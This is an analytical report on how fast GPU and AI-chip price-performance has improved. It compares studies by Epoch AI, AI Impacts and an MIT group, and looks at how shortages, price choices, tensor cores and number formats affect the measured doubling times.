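Many GPUs have a known speed but no known price, and leaving them out could have skewed the result. Epoch AI checked this by fitting the speed trend to all 1,848 GPUs with known speeds, and got nearly the same line. The GPUs with known prices tended to be faster models, perhaps because people are more interested in what those cost.

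The machine learning group came from 75 papers that introduced milestone AI models. The research used 42 different GPU models, 26 of which were in the price dataset. The group's faster doubling time of 2.07 years may reflect which GPUs AI labs bought more than how fast the hardware improved. The older GPUs in the group offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. If AI labs became willing to spend more on top hardware, price-performance in this group would rise faster than the hardware itself improved. With only 26 GPUs, the difference from the full dataset also isn't statistically significant.

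Epoch AI reported that the best-value GPUs improved significantly more slowly than GPUs in general, but the evidence is borderline. Based on the two confidence intervals, the growth rates differ by about two standard errors, which is right at the usual threshold for significance. This calculation treats the two groups as separate samples, although the 57 best GPUs are also part of the full set of 470.

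Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years. It considered anything below two years or above three implausible, and it set aside the machine learning figure because changes in what labs bought could explain it. This matched the 2.5 years that Ajeya Cotra had assumed for the mid-2020s in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, although Cotra put the doubling time between 2008 and 2018 at three to four years. Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, gives nearly the same results, with 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.5 for GPUs in general.

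The 2.95-year trend is more accurate for a lab that can choose the best-value chip. Its interval extends to 3.5 years, well above the limit that Epoch AI considered plausible.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's summary gives different figures from Bergal's own. It lists Bergal's FP32 result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, or tenfold in 14.7 years, but Bergal concluded that a tenfold improvement took 17 years, a doubling time of about 5.1. The 14.7-year figure is almost exactly halfway between the release-price estimate of 12.5 years and the street-price estimate of 17, so it may be an average of the two. For FP16 multiply-adds, Epoch AI lists a doubling time of 1.8 years, while Bergal's rounded estimate of tenfold in five years works out to 1.5.

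The gap between 5.1 and 2.46 years is easier to understand in steps. All the rows below use FP32 peak speed.

| Study | GPUs and prices | Years covered | Tenfold time (years) | Doubling time (years) | Rise over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest, street price | 2011–2020 | 17 | 5.1 | 8-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest, release price | 2011–2019 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 13-fold |
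| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest, release price | 2007–2020 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 16-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value of each month | 2006–2021 | 9.8 | 2.95 | 34-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All | 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 2.46 | 68-fold |

The choice between street and release prices accounts for a full year of the gap. The street-price series had less far to fall because, as Bergal noticed, it started lower. At the beginning of 2011, the cheapest computing cost about a quarter less at street prices than at release prices, because older cards were selling at a discount.

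A rough calculation suggests that this explains nearly the whole difference over the same years. At a tenfold time of 13.5 years, the release price of computing fell about 4.5-fold between March 2011 and January 2020. The street price started 1.35 times lower, so if both series ended at the same level, it fell only about 3.3-fold, a tenfold time of 16.9 years. In that case, the slower trend in street prices came mostly from discounts that were large in 2011 and had shrunk by 2020. Street prices may still be the better record of what buyers got in those years, as Bergal argued, but release prices are a better guide to how fast the hardware improved.

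Starting in late 2007 instead of 2011 makes little difference. The gap between AI Impacts' doubling time of 3.8 years and Epoch AI's 2.95 is harder to explain because both studies tracked the best value available. The different end dates are one likely reason. AI Impacts' data stopped in January 2020, after the lowest price had been flat since 2017, and a trend line that ends on a plateau is less steep. Epoch AI's data ran into 2021 and included newer cards. The studies also used different numbers of GPUs, and a trend based on a handful of record-setting cards can shift a lot when one card is added or removed. Epoch AI distrusted the FP16 multiply-add estimate for this reason.

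Inflation, by contrast, may hide part of the gap. AI Impacts converted its prices to 2019 dollars, which shortens the doubling time. Epoch AI doesn't mention adjusting its prices. If it didn't, adjusting for inflation of 2% a year would cut its doubling time from 2.95 years to about 2.7 and widen the gap between the studies. Outsiders can't check which cards account for the gap, because AI Impacts posted its spreadsheets but Epoch AI published its code and couldn't publish its data.

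Differences in data can't explain the last step, from the best GPUs to all GPUs, because both rates come from a single dataset. At Epoch AI's two rates, the typical GPU's price-performance roughly doubled relative to the best over 15 years. The average GPU can't offer better value than the best one, so the two trends must eventually converge. Extending the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs over several decades assumes either that the best GPUs will improve faster or that the typical one will overtake them.

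Del Sozzo and colleagues object to studies that mix many kinds of chips for a different reason. They argue that such studies leave out tensor cores or treat them separately from other arithmetic, and some therefore report annual FP16 growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower than their own figure. That figure covers only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, so the choice of chips may explain part of the difference.

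### Whether there was a break

All these FP32 estimates show a slowdown from the old pace of a tenfold rise every four years. The slowdown is slight for Median Group, whose tenfold time is 5.0 years, and large for AI Impacts, whose tenfold times are three to four times the old four years. Compared with the slower baseline of a tenfold rise every 7.7 years, Epoch AI's GPUs kept pace, but AI Impacts' tenfold times are still about 1.6 times as long for release prices and 2.2 times as long for street prices.

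None of these studies has reliable GPU data from before 2006, so none can compare GPU progress before and after 2008. The claim that the pace fell depends on comparing an older series, mostly for CPUs, with a newer one for GPUs.

The GPU data show little sign of a lasting change of pace before 2020. AI Impacts saw no slowing between 2011 and 2017, and Bergal got similar rates with and without the years after 2016. The lowest release price stopped falling from early 2009 to 2011 and again from 2017 to the end of the data, but it resumed its fall after the first pause. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to each group of GPUs, a method that can't detect a change of pace.

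GPU prices were falling more slowly than the old trend, but Grace noticed that some were already much lower than that trend predicted, while others were higher. A simple slowdown doesn't explain this. Possible explanations were that the researchers had converted badly between different measures of speed, or that the data didn't cover a period of faster growth.

The switch from CPUs to GPUs could have produced a period of faster progress. The cheapest CPU that AI Impacts checked in 2017 cost about $0.71 per billion FLOP/s, and the cheapest GPU that year cost about $0.03. A buyer who switched would have got about 24 times as much computing per dollar, equal to five and a half years of progress at the old rate of tenfold every four years. This comparison favors the GPU because its figure is a peak speed while the CPU's is a test result, and results from different versions of that CPU test differed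 by up to a factor of five. Even if the true gain was only fivefold, it would equal almost three years of progress at the old rate.

Whether the pace fell depends partly on whether the gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs counts as progress. Someone who bought CPUs in 2005 and GPUs in 2017 would have seen computing per dollar rise much faster than either the CPU or the GPU trend. But a buyer can make that switch only once, and GPUs were already the cheapest option by 2017. Any later jump had to come from new hardware, as it did with tensor cores.

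## What did the 2020 chip shortage do to GPU prices and to the measured trend?

In September 2020, NVIDIA released the RTX 3080 at a list price of $700, which bought 42.6 billion FP32 FLOP/s per dollar. That was 2.6 times as much as the GTX 1080 Ti offered in March 2017, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years. But for most of the next two years, few people could buy an RTX 3080 for $700. On 1 January 2022 the card was selling on eBay for $1,783, or 16.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about the same as the 16.2 billion the GTX 1080 Ti had offered at its list price almost five years earlier.

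### The shortage, 2020 to 2022

During the lockdowns of 2020, people bought computers for work, school and games. NVIDIA and AMD design GPUs but pay other companies to make them, and those companies' factories were also busy with other chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, so supply couldn't catch up quickly. Guru3D's *AMD and NVIDIA GPU pricing have returned to normal levels* (2022) blamed the high prices on the pandemic and on component shortages. Resellers also bought cards as soon as shops had them and sold them at a markup.

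Cryptocurrency miners added to the demand. They use GPUs to run calculations that earn new coins, so what they will pay for a card depends on what it can earn. Tom's Hardware's *Most GPUs Now Start Below MSRP* (2022) reported that a lot of 100 RTX 3070 cards, which had a list price (MSRP) of $500, apparently sold for $1,600 each in April 2021. It also noted a strong correlation between card prices and mining profits. Ethereum, the main coin that people mined with GPUs, fell below $900 in June 2022. By August even an RTX 3090 earned only about $2.50 a day, so a miner who had paid its $1,500 list price would have needed 600 days to earn the money back.

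The article's price lists show how far three cards rose and fell:

| Card | List price | eBay, 1 January 2022 | Shops, 1 August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $700 | $1,783 | $800 |
| RTX 3060 | $330 | $761 | $390 |
| RX 6900 XT | $1,000 | $1,527 | $749 |

eBay prices probably overstate what the average buyer paid. The seven RTX 30 cards with January prices in that article averaged 120% above list on eBay. For the same week, the German hardware site 3DCenter, whose figures Wccftech published, put the whole RTX 30 series at 85% above list. 3DCenter's premium then shrank to 57% in mid-February, 17% in mid-April and 2% on 19 June 2022, when AMD's RX 6000 series was already 8% below list.

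June 2022 is therefore a fair date for the return to list prices, although individual cards differed. The RX 6900 XT was back at $1,000 after rebates by April (TechSpot, 2022), while the RTX 3080 still cost $740 in September (Tom's Hardware, *GeForce RTX 3080 Falls to $740 Amid Continued GPU Price Cuts*, 2022).

### Why the main studies barely register it

AI Impacts' street prices stop in January 2020, eight months before the RTX 3080 went on sale. Epoch AI's data run into 2021 but include only one price for each of the 470 GPUs, so they wouldn't show a card rising from $500 at release to $1,179 a year later. The shortage could have affected Epoch AI's result only if the prices recorded for cards released in late 2020 and 2021 were street prices.

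That is unlikely, though Epoch AI doesn't state which kind of price it used. Median Group's data predate the shortage, so the data on the newest cards must have come from Sun and colleagues, presumably from a version updated after their 2019 paper. That paper has no prices, but its listed sources are TechPowerUp, WikiChip and the makers' websites. AI Impacts took many of its release prices from TechPowerUp, so Epoch AI's prices are probably release prices too.

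Later work has the same limitation. The series that Our World in Data publishes uses launch prices, and Del Sozzo and colleagues use release prices, so a shortage can affect either trend only if it changes the list prices of new models.

### How far high prices can bend a trend

Street prices can change the result a lot when a study compares only two dates. If the true doubling time is 2.5 years, ten years bring four doublings, a 16-fold rise. If the final price is twice list, the buyer gets only an 8-fold rise, which is three doublings, and the measured doubling time becomes 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 years. For a period of T years, a true doubling time D and a final price m times list,

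measured doubling time = T ÷ (T/D − log₂ m)

With the RTX 3080's eBay price in January 2022, m is 2.55 and the result is 3.8 years.

A line fitted through all the years dilutes the error. Suppose there is one data point a year from year 0 to year 10, and only the last is wrong, by one doubling. In a least-squares fit, an error in one point changes the slope by

error × distance from the middle year ÷ sum of all the squared distances

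The last point is 5 years from the middle year, and the squared distances of all the points from that year add up to 110. The slope falls by 5/110, or 0.045 doublings a year, from 0.4 to 0.355, which lengthens the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.8. The other fitted results below use the same method.

| Method | Years at twice list price | Measured doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First and last year only | Year 10 | 3.3 |
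| Line through years 0–10 | Year 10 | 2.8 |
| Line through years 0–10 | Years 9 and 10 | 3.1 |
| Line through years 0–15 | Years 9 and 10 | 2.6 |

If the data end with two years of high prices, the earlier years do little to dilute their effect on the trend. The effect is diluted much more once a few normal years follow, because the high-price years then lie near the middle of the period, where a point has little effect on the slope.

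The same formula gives a rough limit on the error in Epoch AI's estimate. If every card from 2021 was recorded at twice its list price, and each year from 2006 to 2021 had the same number of cards, correcting the prices would shorten the doubling time from 2.46 years to 2.33, which is still inside Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval.

### The mining boom of 2017 as a test

AI Impacts' street prices include an earlier spike, when the cryptocurrency mining boom pushed up card prices in 2017. Ending the FP32 fit before the boom shortens the time for a tenfold improvement in price-performance only from 17 years to 16, and the doubling time from 5.1 years to 4.8.

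The effect was small partly because the data start in March 2011 and continue for more than a year after the boom, so the high prices fall well inside the period. Miners may not account for all of the one-year difference, because the lowest release price per FLOP/s also stopped falling in 2017, and miners don't set release prices.

### Did list prices stay higher?

Some cards released during the shortage had high list prices. Tom's Hardware judged in *Graphics Card Prices Dropped 11% in February* (2022) that a budget design like AMD's $200 RX 6500 XT would once have sold for about $120, and that the list prices of the RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti were inflated too. By the site's August 2022 figures, the 3070 Ti ran games about 4% faster than the 3070 but had a 20% higher list price.

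In August 2022 shops sold cards below these list prices, with the RTX 3080 Ti at $950 instead of $1,200 and the RX 6500 XT at $168. A study that uses release prices will therefore understate the value these cards offered once the shortage ended.

PC Gamer's *Shocking but not surprising* reported that the average price of cards sold by one German retailer roughly doubled between February 2020 and 2023, from $455 to $880 for NVIDIA and from $315 to $640 for AMD. PC Gamer got the figures secondhand through Twitter. The averages also depend on which cards people bought, so they would rise if customers moved to faster models, even if no model's price increased.

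Comparing two cards at similar list prices avoids that problem. The RTX 5070 Ti, which NVIDIA released in early 2025 at $749, offers 58.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar, only 38% more than the RTX 3080 did in 2020. The doubling time between them was about 9.5 years, or about 6 after adjusting for inflation, compared with 2.5 years from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 3080. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown because the RTX 3080's peak speed was exceptionally high for its price. NVIDIA had just changed its design so that units previously reserved for whole-number arithmetic could also do FP32, which raised peak speed more than it sped up real programs.

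The shortage is also hard to blame for all of the slowdown. Among cards priced at $200 to $250, TechSpot found disappointing gains in every NVIDIA generation since the GTX 1060 of 2016. The GTX 1660, released in 2019, before the shortage, improved performance per dollar by only 20% after inflation. The shortage may have taught makers that buyers would pay more, but list prices alone can't separate this effect from higher manufacturing costs.

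### Dearer memory in 2025 and 2026

A different shortage began in late 2025, when AI data centers were buying so much memory that less factory capacity was left for other products, including graphics card memory. TechSpot (2026) tracked the cheapest card in stock in ten countries and found that prices were lowest in November 2025, when an RTX 5080 cost $980 in the US, just under its $999 list price. By July 2026 the price of DDR5, the main memory in new PCs, had more than quadrupled, but graphics cards averaged only 16% above list price.

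Sales were slow, so shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier. The increases also depended on a card's memory. In July, most 8 GB cards were close to list price, while NVIDIA's 16 GB cards were about 20% above it and the 32 GB RTX 5090 was 94% above it. In the previous shortage, the price of nearly every card had risen sharply.

Prices rose quickly once the old stock ran down. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics card prices climb*, reported increases of up to 30% in South Korea from August, driven by memory and chip manufacturing costs. At the start of September, GPUs averaged 28% above list price, according to Connor's *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* (2026). By late October the average was 44% above list, and 58% in the US and Canada, according to TechSpot survey figures in Thanh Niên's *Thị trường GPU cuối năm* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling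 Out of Control* (2026) put the rise over three months at 35%, although going from 16% to 44% above list is a rise of only 24%. The 35% and 24% figures may cover different sets of cards.

Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reported that the card's US price reached $1,999 on 29 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal* then found the cheapest one in stock at $2,200, while NVIDIA no longer listed the card in its own online store. The RTX 5070 Ti cost at least $1,400 in November, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 to cost $3,000*, which also reported rumors of further increases.

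At that price, the RTX 5070 Ti offered less computing per dollar than the RTX 3080 had at its list price six years earlier:

| Date | Card | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti | $699 (list) | 16.2 |
| September 2020 | RTX 3080 | $700 (list) | 42.6 |
| January 2022 | RTX 3080 | $1,783 (eBay) | 16.7 |
| August 2022 | RTX 3080 | $800 (shops) | 37.3 |
| November 2025 | RTX 5070 Ti | $730 (shops) | 60.2 |
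| November 2026 | RTX 5070 Ti | $1,400 (shops) | 31.4 |

The last two rows show the endpoint problem in real prices. The doubling time since the GTX 1080 Ti is 4.6 years if the comparison ends in November 2025 and about 10 years if it ends in November 2026. The newer card's speed was the same on both dates, and a study that uses release prices would list it at $749 for both.

For gaming cards, the effect on buyers has therefore been similar to that of 2021, and it has already reduced sales. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reported that desktop graphics card shipments fell 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with average third-quarter growth of 13.6% over the past ten years. Some buyers had bought early to avoid price increases, which also lowered the figure. Peddie expects makers may respond by raising prices or keeping memory sizes the same for longer.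 If they raise the list prices of their next cards, the memory shortage will start to affect studies that use release prices.

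## Do AI data-center chips improve faster than other GPUs?

The estimates so far mix gaming cards with server chips, but most large-scale AI work runs on data-center GPUs, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. In 2024, it estimated growth of about 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found doubling times of 2.5 years in FP32 and 2.0 years in FP16 for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

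The MIT group estimates that AI data-center chips gained speed much faster than GPUs overall. Their prices also rose quickly, so their FP32 performance per dollar grew at about the same pace as that of GPUs in general. The faster growth measured in FP16 depends on a disputed choice about how to count tensor cores.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

The 2023 study by Epoch AI covers 47 chips commonly used in notable machine learning experiments since 2010, including NVIDIA GPUs and Google's AI chips, called TPUs. For the 33 chips with prices, FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. The figure for GPUs in general was 2.5 years, within that interval, so the study doesn't show that AI chips improved faster.

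For chips with a known release price, Epoch AI adjusted the price for inflation and spread it over two years of use. Customers could only rent TPUs, so Epoch AI used Google's cloud prices on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% was profit. Those prices are probably lower than what older TPUs rented for when they were new. If so, the older TPUs look like better value than they were, and the trend looks slower than it was.

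Epoch AI reported a price-performance doubling time only for FP32. Its chart also has trend lines for FP16 and INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format, but none for FP16 on tensor cores, because too few chips had that figure. On average, a chip's tensor cores ran FP16 about eight times as fast as its general units ran FP32. An FP32 trend leaves out this gain, which equals about seven years of progress in peak FP32 speed, which doubled every 2.3 years. The choice of format also changes which chip is the best buy. AMD's RX 7900 XTX gaming card offered the most computing per dollar in FP32, but in INT4, a 4-bit whole-number format, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much as the AMD card.

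In October 2024, Epoch AI followed this study with a larger database, *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024), which has since grown from over 100 chips to more than 180. It includes chips that have trained notable AI models and others clearly designed for machine learning, such as those of the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Alongside the database, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year, a finding from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024).

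A doubling time of 2.1 years is growth of 39% a year, nine percentage points above the newer estimate of 30%. The difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the 2023 study's interval of 27% to 54% a year includes 30%, and Epoch AI changed the set of chips between the two estimates.

Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates prices. To compare leading data-center chips, it now divides the price of a DGX, NVIDIA's server with eight GPUs, by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the server and of the connections between chips. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices.

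Using server prices instead of GPU prices probably makes little difference to the trend. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 essay, estimates that the price-performance of NVIDIA's leading AI chips improved by about 27% a year at server prices, and notes that the trend is similar at GPU prices alone. The server price rose from $183,000 in about 2017 to $349,000 in about 2023, both in 2023 dollars, or 11% a year. The essay calls its 27% consistent with an Epoch AI estimate of 26% for GPUs in general, but 26% matches Epoch AI's trend for the best-value GPU of each month. The trend for all 470 GPUs was about 33% a year.

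### The MIT study of 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied a narrower set of chips: 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out gaming cards because their graphics features vary from model to model, and because the researchers expect new designs to appear first in expensive products. They included only NVIDIA chips because the company has more than 90% of data-center GPU sales.

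| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 |

Speed per dollar grew much more slowly than speed because prices also rose. Speed grew by a factor of 1.623 a year and price by a factor of 1.148, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of roughly 1.623 ÷ 1.148, or 1.41. For the fastest GPU of each year, 18 chips in all, the price rose even more quickly, by 22.7% a year. These chips gained FP16 speed faster than the full set, at 68.7% a year, but their speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly.

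Prices are the weakest part of the data, because NVIDIA usually announces none for its most powerful chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. The prices range from $1,300 to $55,000, and release year explains only about half of the variation. Some of them come from Epoch AI's dataset, so the two groups' estimates aren't fully independent.

The 68 chips with known prices seem to have gained speed at about the same rate as the full set of 102 GPUs. Multiplying their annual growth factor for FP16 speed per dollar (1.408) by the one for price (1.148) gives 1.616, or 61.6% growth in speed a year, close to the 62.3% for all 102. This doesn't show whether the 34 missing prices followed the same trend.

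The prices are also not adjusted for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, adjusting for it would shorten the doubling times to about 1.9 years in FP16 and 2.3 years in FP32.

The MIT fit counts every model equally, so it also has a milder form of the weighting problem that Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize in other studies. Their list includes six versions of the K40, some of which Epoch AI dropped as duplicates in 2022.

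### The two groups compared

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare their growth rates with Epoch AI's:

| Growth per year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

Epoch AI's figure for FP16 speed comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). These rates depend on the choice of chips and formats, even within Epoch AI's work. When it announced its database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year.

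Epoch AI and the MIT group (Del Sozzo and colleagues) report nearly the same growth in FP32 speed per dollar, but this is partly a coincidence. The MIT group found that speed grew by 51% a year and prices by 15%. Epoch AI found that speed grew by 28% a year and speed per dollar by 30%, which implies that prices fell by between 1% and 2% a year if both figures describe the same chips. In that case, the MIT group's much faster growth in price almost cancels out its much faster growth in speed. Adjusting the MIT prices for inflation, as Epoch AI already does, would raise the MIT figure for FP32 speed per dollar to about 35% a year.

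Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the mix of chips in Epoch AI's dataset and its separate treatment of tensor cores.

### One series or two

Epoch AI's database lists a chip's FP16 speed on its general units and on its tensor cores in separate columns. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a single series, which gives the speed of the general units until tensor cores become available and the speed of the tensor cores after that. The switch comes in 2017 for FP16 and in 2020 for FP32.

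One argument is that general units and tensor cores compete for space on the same chip. NVIDIA has cut back the FP64 units on its newest GPUs, which leaves more room for tensor cores. A separate trend for general units would show slow progress, even though NVIDIA was moving resources to the arithmetic that AI customers wanted.

Separate trends for general units and tensor cores can also miss a real gain. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, was its first GPU with tensor cores. Epoch AI lists the V100's FP16 performance as 31 TFLOP/s on general units and 120 TFLOP/s on tensor cores. Neither trend includes this almost fourfold jump, because the first leaves out tensor-core performance and the second starts at the V100's level. Anyone who moved AI work from older chips to the V100 could still benefit from it.

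The case for two series is that tensor cores do only matrix arithmetic, so they can't replace general units in scientific programs that do little of it. Combining the series also mixes different levels of precision. For simplicity, Del Sozzo and colleagues treat TF32, a tensor-core format that NVIDIA designed to stand in for FP32, as FP32 itself. TF32 covers the same range of numbers but drops 13 of the 32 bits before multiplying, so the 31% growth in FP32 speed per dollar partly reflects a change to less precise arithmetic.

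*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a third group's study of whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated content or produce it again, applies the MIT method to the data-center GPUs in Epoch AI's database, using their tensor-core speeds in FP16. The price of a TFLOP/s fell by 30% a year, which is a 43% rise in computing per dollar, or a doubling time of 1.9 years. That is almost the same as the MIT figure of 41%, and faster than Epoch AI's 30%, which is also a rise in computing per dollar.

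The FP16 gap therefore disappears with tensor cores and data-center GPUs, even in Epoch AI's data. The test can't show how much each change contributed, because both happened at once.

For AI work, the combined series is closer to what buyers got, because most of the calculation is matrix arithmetic. Our World in Data limits its chart to GPUs that were used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning. The chart still measures performance in FP32, though Our World in Data warns that modern training usually uses faster, less precise formats.

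### Jumps that can't repeat

Researchers also disagree on how to treat chips from before 2016, which have no FP16 speed. Epoch AI's FP16 series for NVIDIA starts with the P100, the company's first GPU with FP16 hardware, while Del Sozzo and colleagues extend theirs back to 2007 by using the FP32 speeds of older chips.

They defend this as a description of what users experienced, since a program that used 16-bit numbers on an older GPU ran on its FP32 units at FP32 speed. But the method adds a twofold jump in 2016, when the P100's general units could do FP16 at twice their FP32 speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law, a faster trend named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for mixing number formats in a similar way. They reply that they don't assume formats will keep shrinking.

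Sparsity raises the same problem. Many of the numbers in an AI model can be zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip some of it when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which doubles their peak speed. Few workloads fit this pattern automatically, so Del Sozzo and colleagues report results with and without it. Counting sparsity raises growth in speed per dollar from 41% to 50% a year in FP16 and from 31% to 40% in FP32. They also claim that other studies understate FP16 progress by 26 to 37 percentage points, but the 37-point gap is between their own figure for speed with sparsity (73%) and Epoch AI's figure without it (36%).

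It is possible to estimate how much a single jump adds to a fitted trend. Suppose the MIT data contained one chip a year from 2007 to 2025. The middle year is 2016, and the squared distances of all the years from it add up to 570. If a feature doubles the speed of every chip from a certain year onward, it raises the slope by

sum of those years' distances from 2016 ÷ 570

Sparsity arrived in 2020, so the distances are 4 to 9 and add up to 39. The slope rises by 0.068 doublings a year. Adding this to the 0.494 doublings a year for FP16 speed per dollar gives growth of about 48% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 50%, so the simplified calculation is fairly accurate.

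The same formula can remove the earlier jumps:

| FP16 speed per dollar | Doublings per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| MIT trend without sparsity | 0.494 | 2.0 |
| After removing the twofold jump of 2016 | 0.415 | 2.4 |
| After also removing the almost fourfold jump of 2017 | 0.261 | 3.8 |

About half of the measured growth came from two changes that NVIDIA can't make again, so the third row may be a better guide for forecasting than the first. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the rates they measured, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as less precise formats.

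The third row may be too pessimistic, because tensor cores kept improving faster than general units after they arrived. Between NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 and its Blackwell Ultra of 2025, FP32 speed on general units rose from 16 to 80 TFLOP/s, or 22% a year, while FP16 speed on tensor cores rose from 120 to 2,500 TFLOP/s, or 45% a year.

### From the P100 to the H100

The P100 and H100 show how much the choice of format matters. NVIDIA announced the P100 in April 2016, before its GPUs had tensor cores. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022 and puts its 2023 price at $30,000, or about $32,500 in late-2025 dollars.

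Other figures on the same page imply that the P100 cost about $7,800 in late-2025 dollars. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 had 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 and 2.33 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The H100 therefore had about 16 times the performance per dollar of the P100. Epoch AI measures performance here as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and by that measure the H100 is 53 times as fast as the P100, so it must have cost about 3.35 times as much.

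The H100's 2023 price was about 4.2 times that amount. The table divides each rise in speed by 4.2 and then applies the two-point formula to the 6.5 years between the chips.

| Format and units | P100 (TFLOP/s) | H100 (TFLOP/s) | Rise in speed | Rise in speed per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units | 9.3 | 67 | 7.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 8.2 |
| FP32, with TF32 on the H100's tensor cores | 9.3 | 490 | 53-fold | 13-fold | 1.8 |
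| FP16, with the H100's tensor cores | 19 | 990 | 52-fold | 12.5-fold | 1.8 |
| FP16, with tensor cores and sparsity | 19 | 1,980 | 104-fold | 25-fold | 1.4 |

The same two chips give a doubling time of 8.2 years in FP32 but 1.8 years with tensor cores. The difference comes almost entirely from the tensor cores. Both chips run FP16 on their general units about twice as fast as FP32, so switching to FP16 without using tensor cores would still give a doubling time of eight to nine years.

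Both figures are correct because the gain depends on the type of computation. With the H100, peak computing per dollar rose about 12-fold for a lab that trains AI models in FP16, but less than twofold for a physicist whose program can't use tensor cores, even before counting the cost of electricity.

The slow estimate is also much more sensitive to the price. US consumer prices rose about 35% between 2016 and late 2025, so the P100 cost roughly $5,800 when it was new. In nominal dollars, the FP32 doubling time on general units rises from 8.2 years to more than 13, while the FP16 doubling time with tensor cores rises only from 1.8 years to 1.9. The FP16 figure is close to the MIT group's 2.0 years, which also uses nominal prices.

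### Data-center chips and other GPUs

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), by the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, provides a comparison between the MIT results and other kinds of GPU. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the paper found that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year. Speed per dollar therefore rose by about 32% a year (1 ÷ 0.76), doubling every 2.5 years.

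The 2.5-year estimate uses TechPowerUp prices and speeds for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs of every class, from laptops to data centers, and counts only FP32 speed on general units. The same study reports that speed rose by an average of 23% a year and prices fell by 1%. Those averages imply that speed per dollar grew only 24% a year, doubling every 3.2 years, so the 2.5-year figure may be too short.

The 2.5-year doubling time matches the MIT result for FP32 and Epoch AI's 2.46 years for 470 GPUs. This suggests that data-center chips improve at the same pace as other GPUs, but only the MIT figure includes tensor cores from 2020.

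Without tensor cores, data-center chips seem to improve more slowly. The C870 reached 0.35 TFLOP/s in 2007, and the general units of the Blackwell Ultra reached 80 TFLOP/s in 2025, an increase of 35% a year. After adjusting for the 14.8% annual rise in price, price-performance grew about 18% a year, a doubling time of 4.2 years. This estimate is rough because it uses the speeds of only two chips, but it is consistent with the weak FP32 result for the P100 and the H100.

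Gaming cards also have tensor cores, so a fair FP16 comparison has to count them too. From the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 5090, FP16 price-performance doubled every 2.1 years in nominal dollars, if the GTX 1080 Ti runs the work in FP32. The MIT trend for data-center GPUs is a doubling every 2.0 years. This compares one pair of cards with a fitted trend, but it gives no sign that data-center chips improve faster when both groups are measured the same way.

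Gaming cards also remain much cheaper for the same peak speed. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices NVIDIA's B200 data-center GPU at $40,000 for 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, or 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At its list price, the RTX 5090 offers 210 billion, almost four times as much. Epoch AI found a similar difference in FP32 in 2023 and noted that a gaming card is much less suitable for training large AI models, which also requires large memories and fast connections between thousands of chips.

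## How much more computing has a dollar bought since 2023?

From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on 24 AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon bought about 49% more computing each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, compared with roughly 2 to 2.6 years in studies of AI chips' release prices. Epoch AI weights each chip by spending, while the release-price studies give every model equal weight.

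### The formula and its unit

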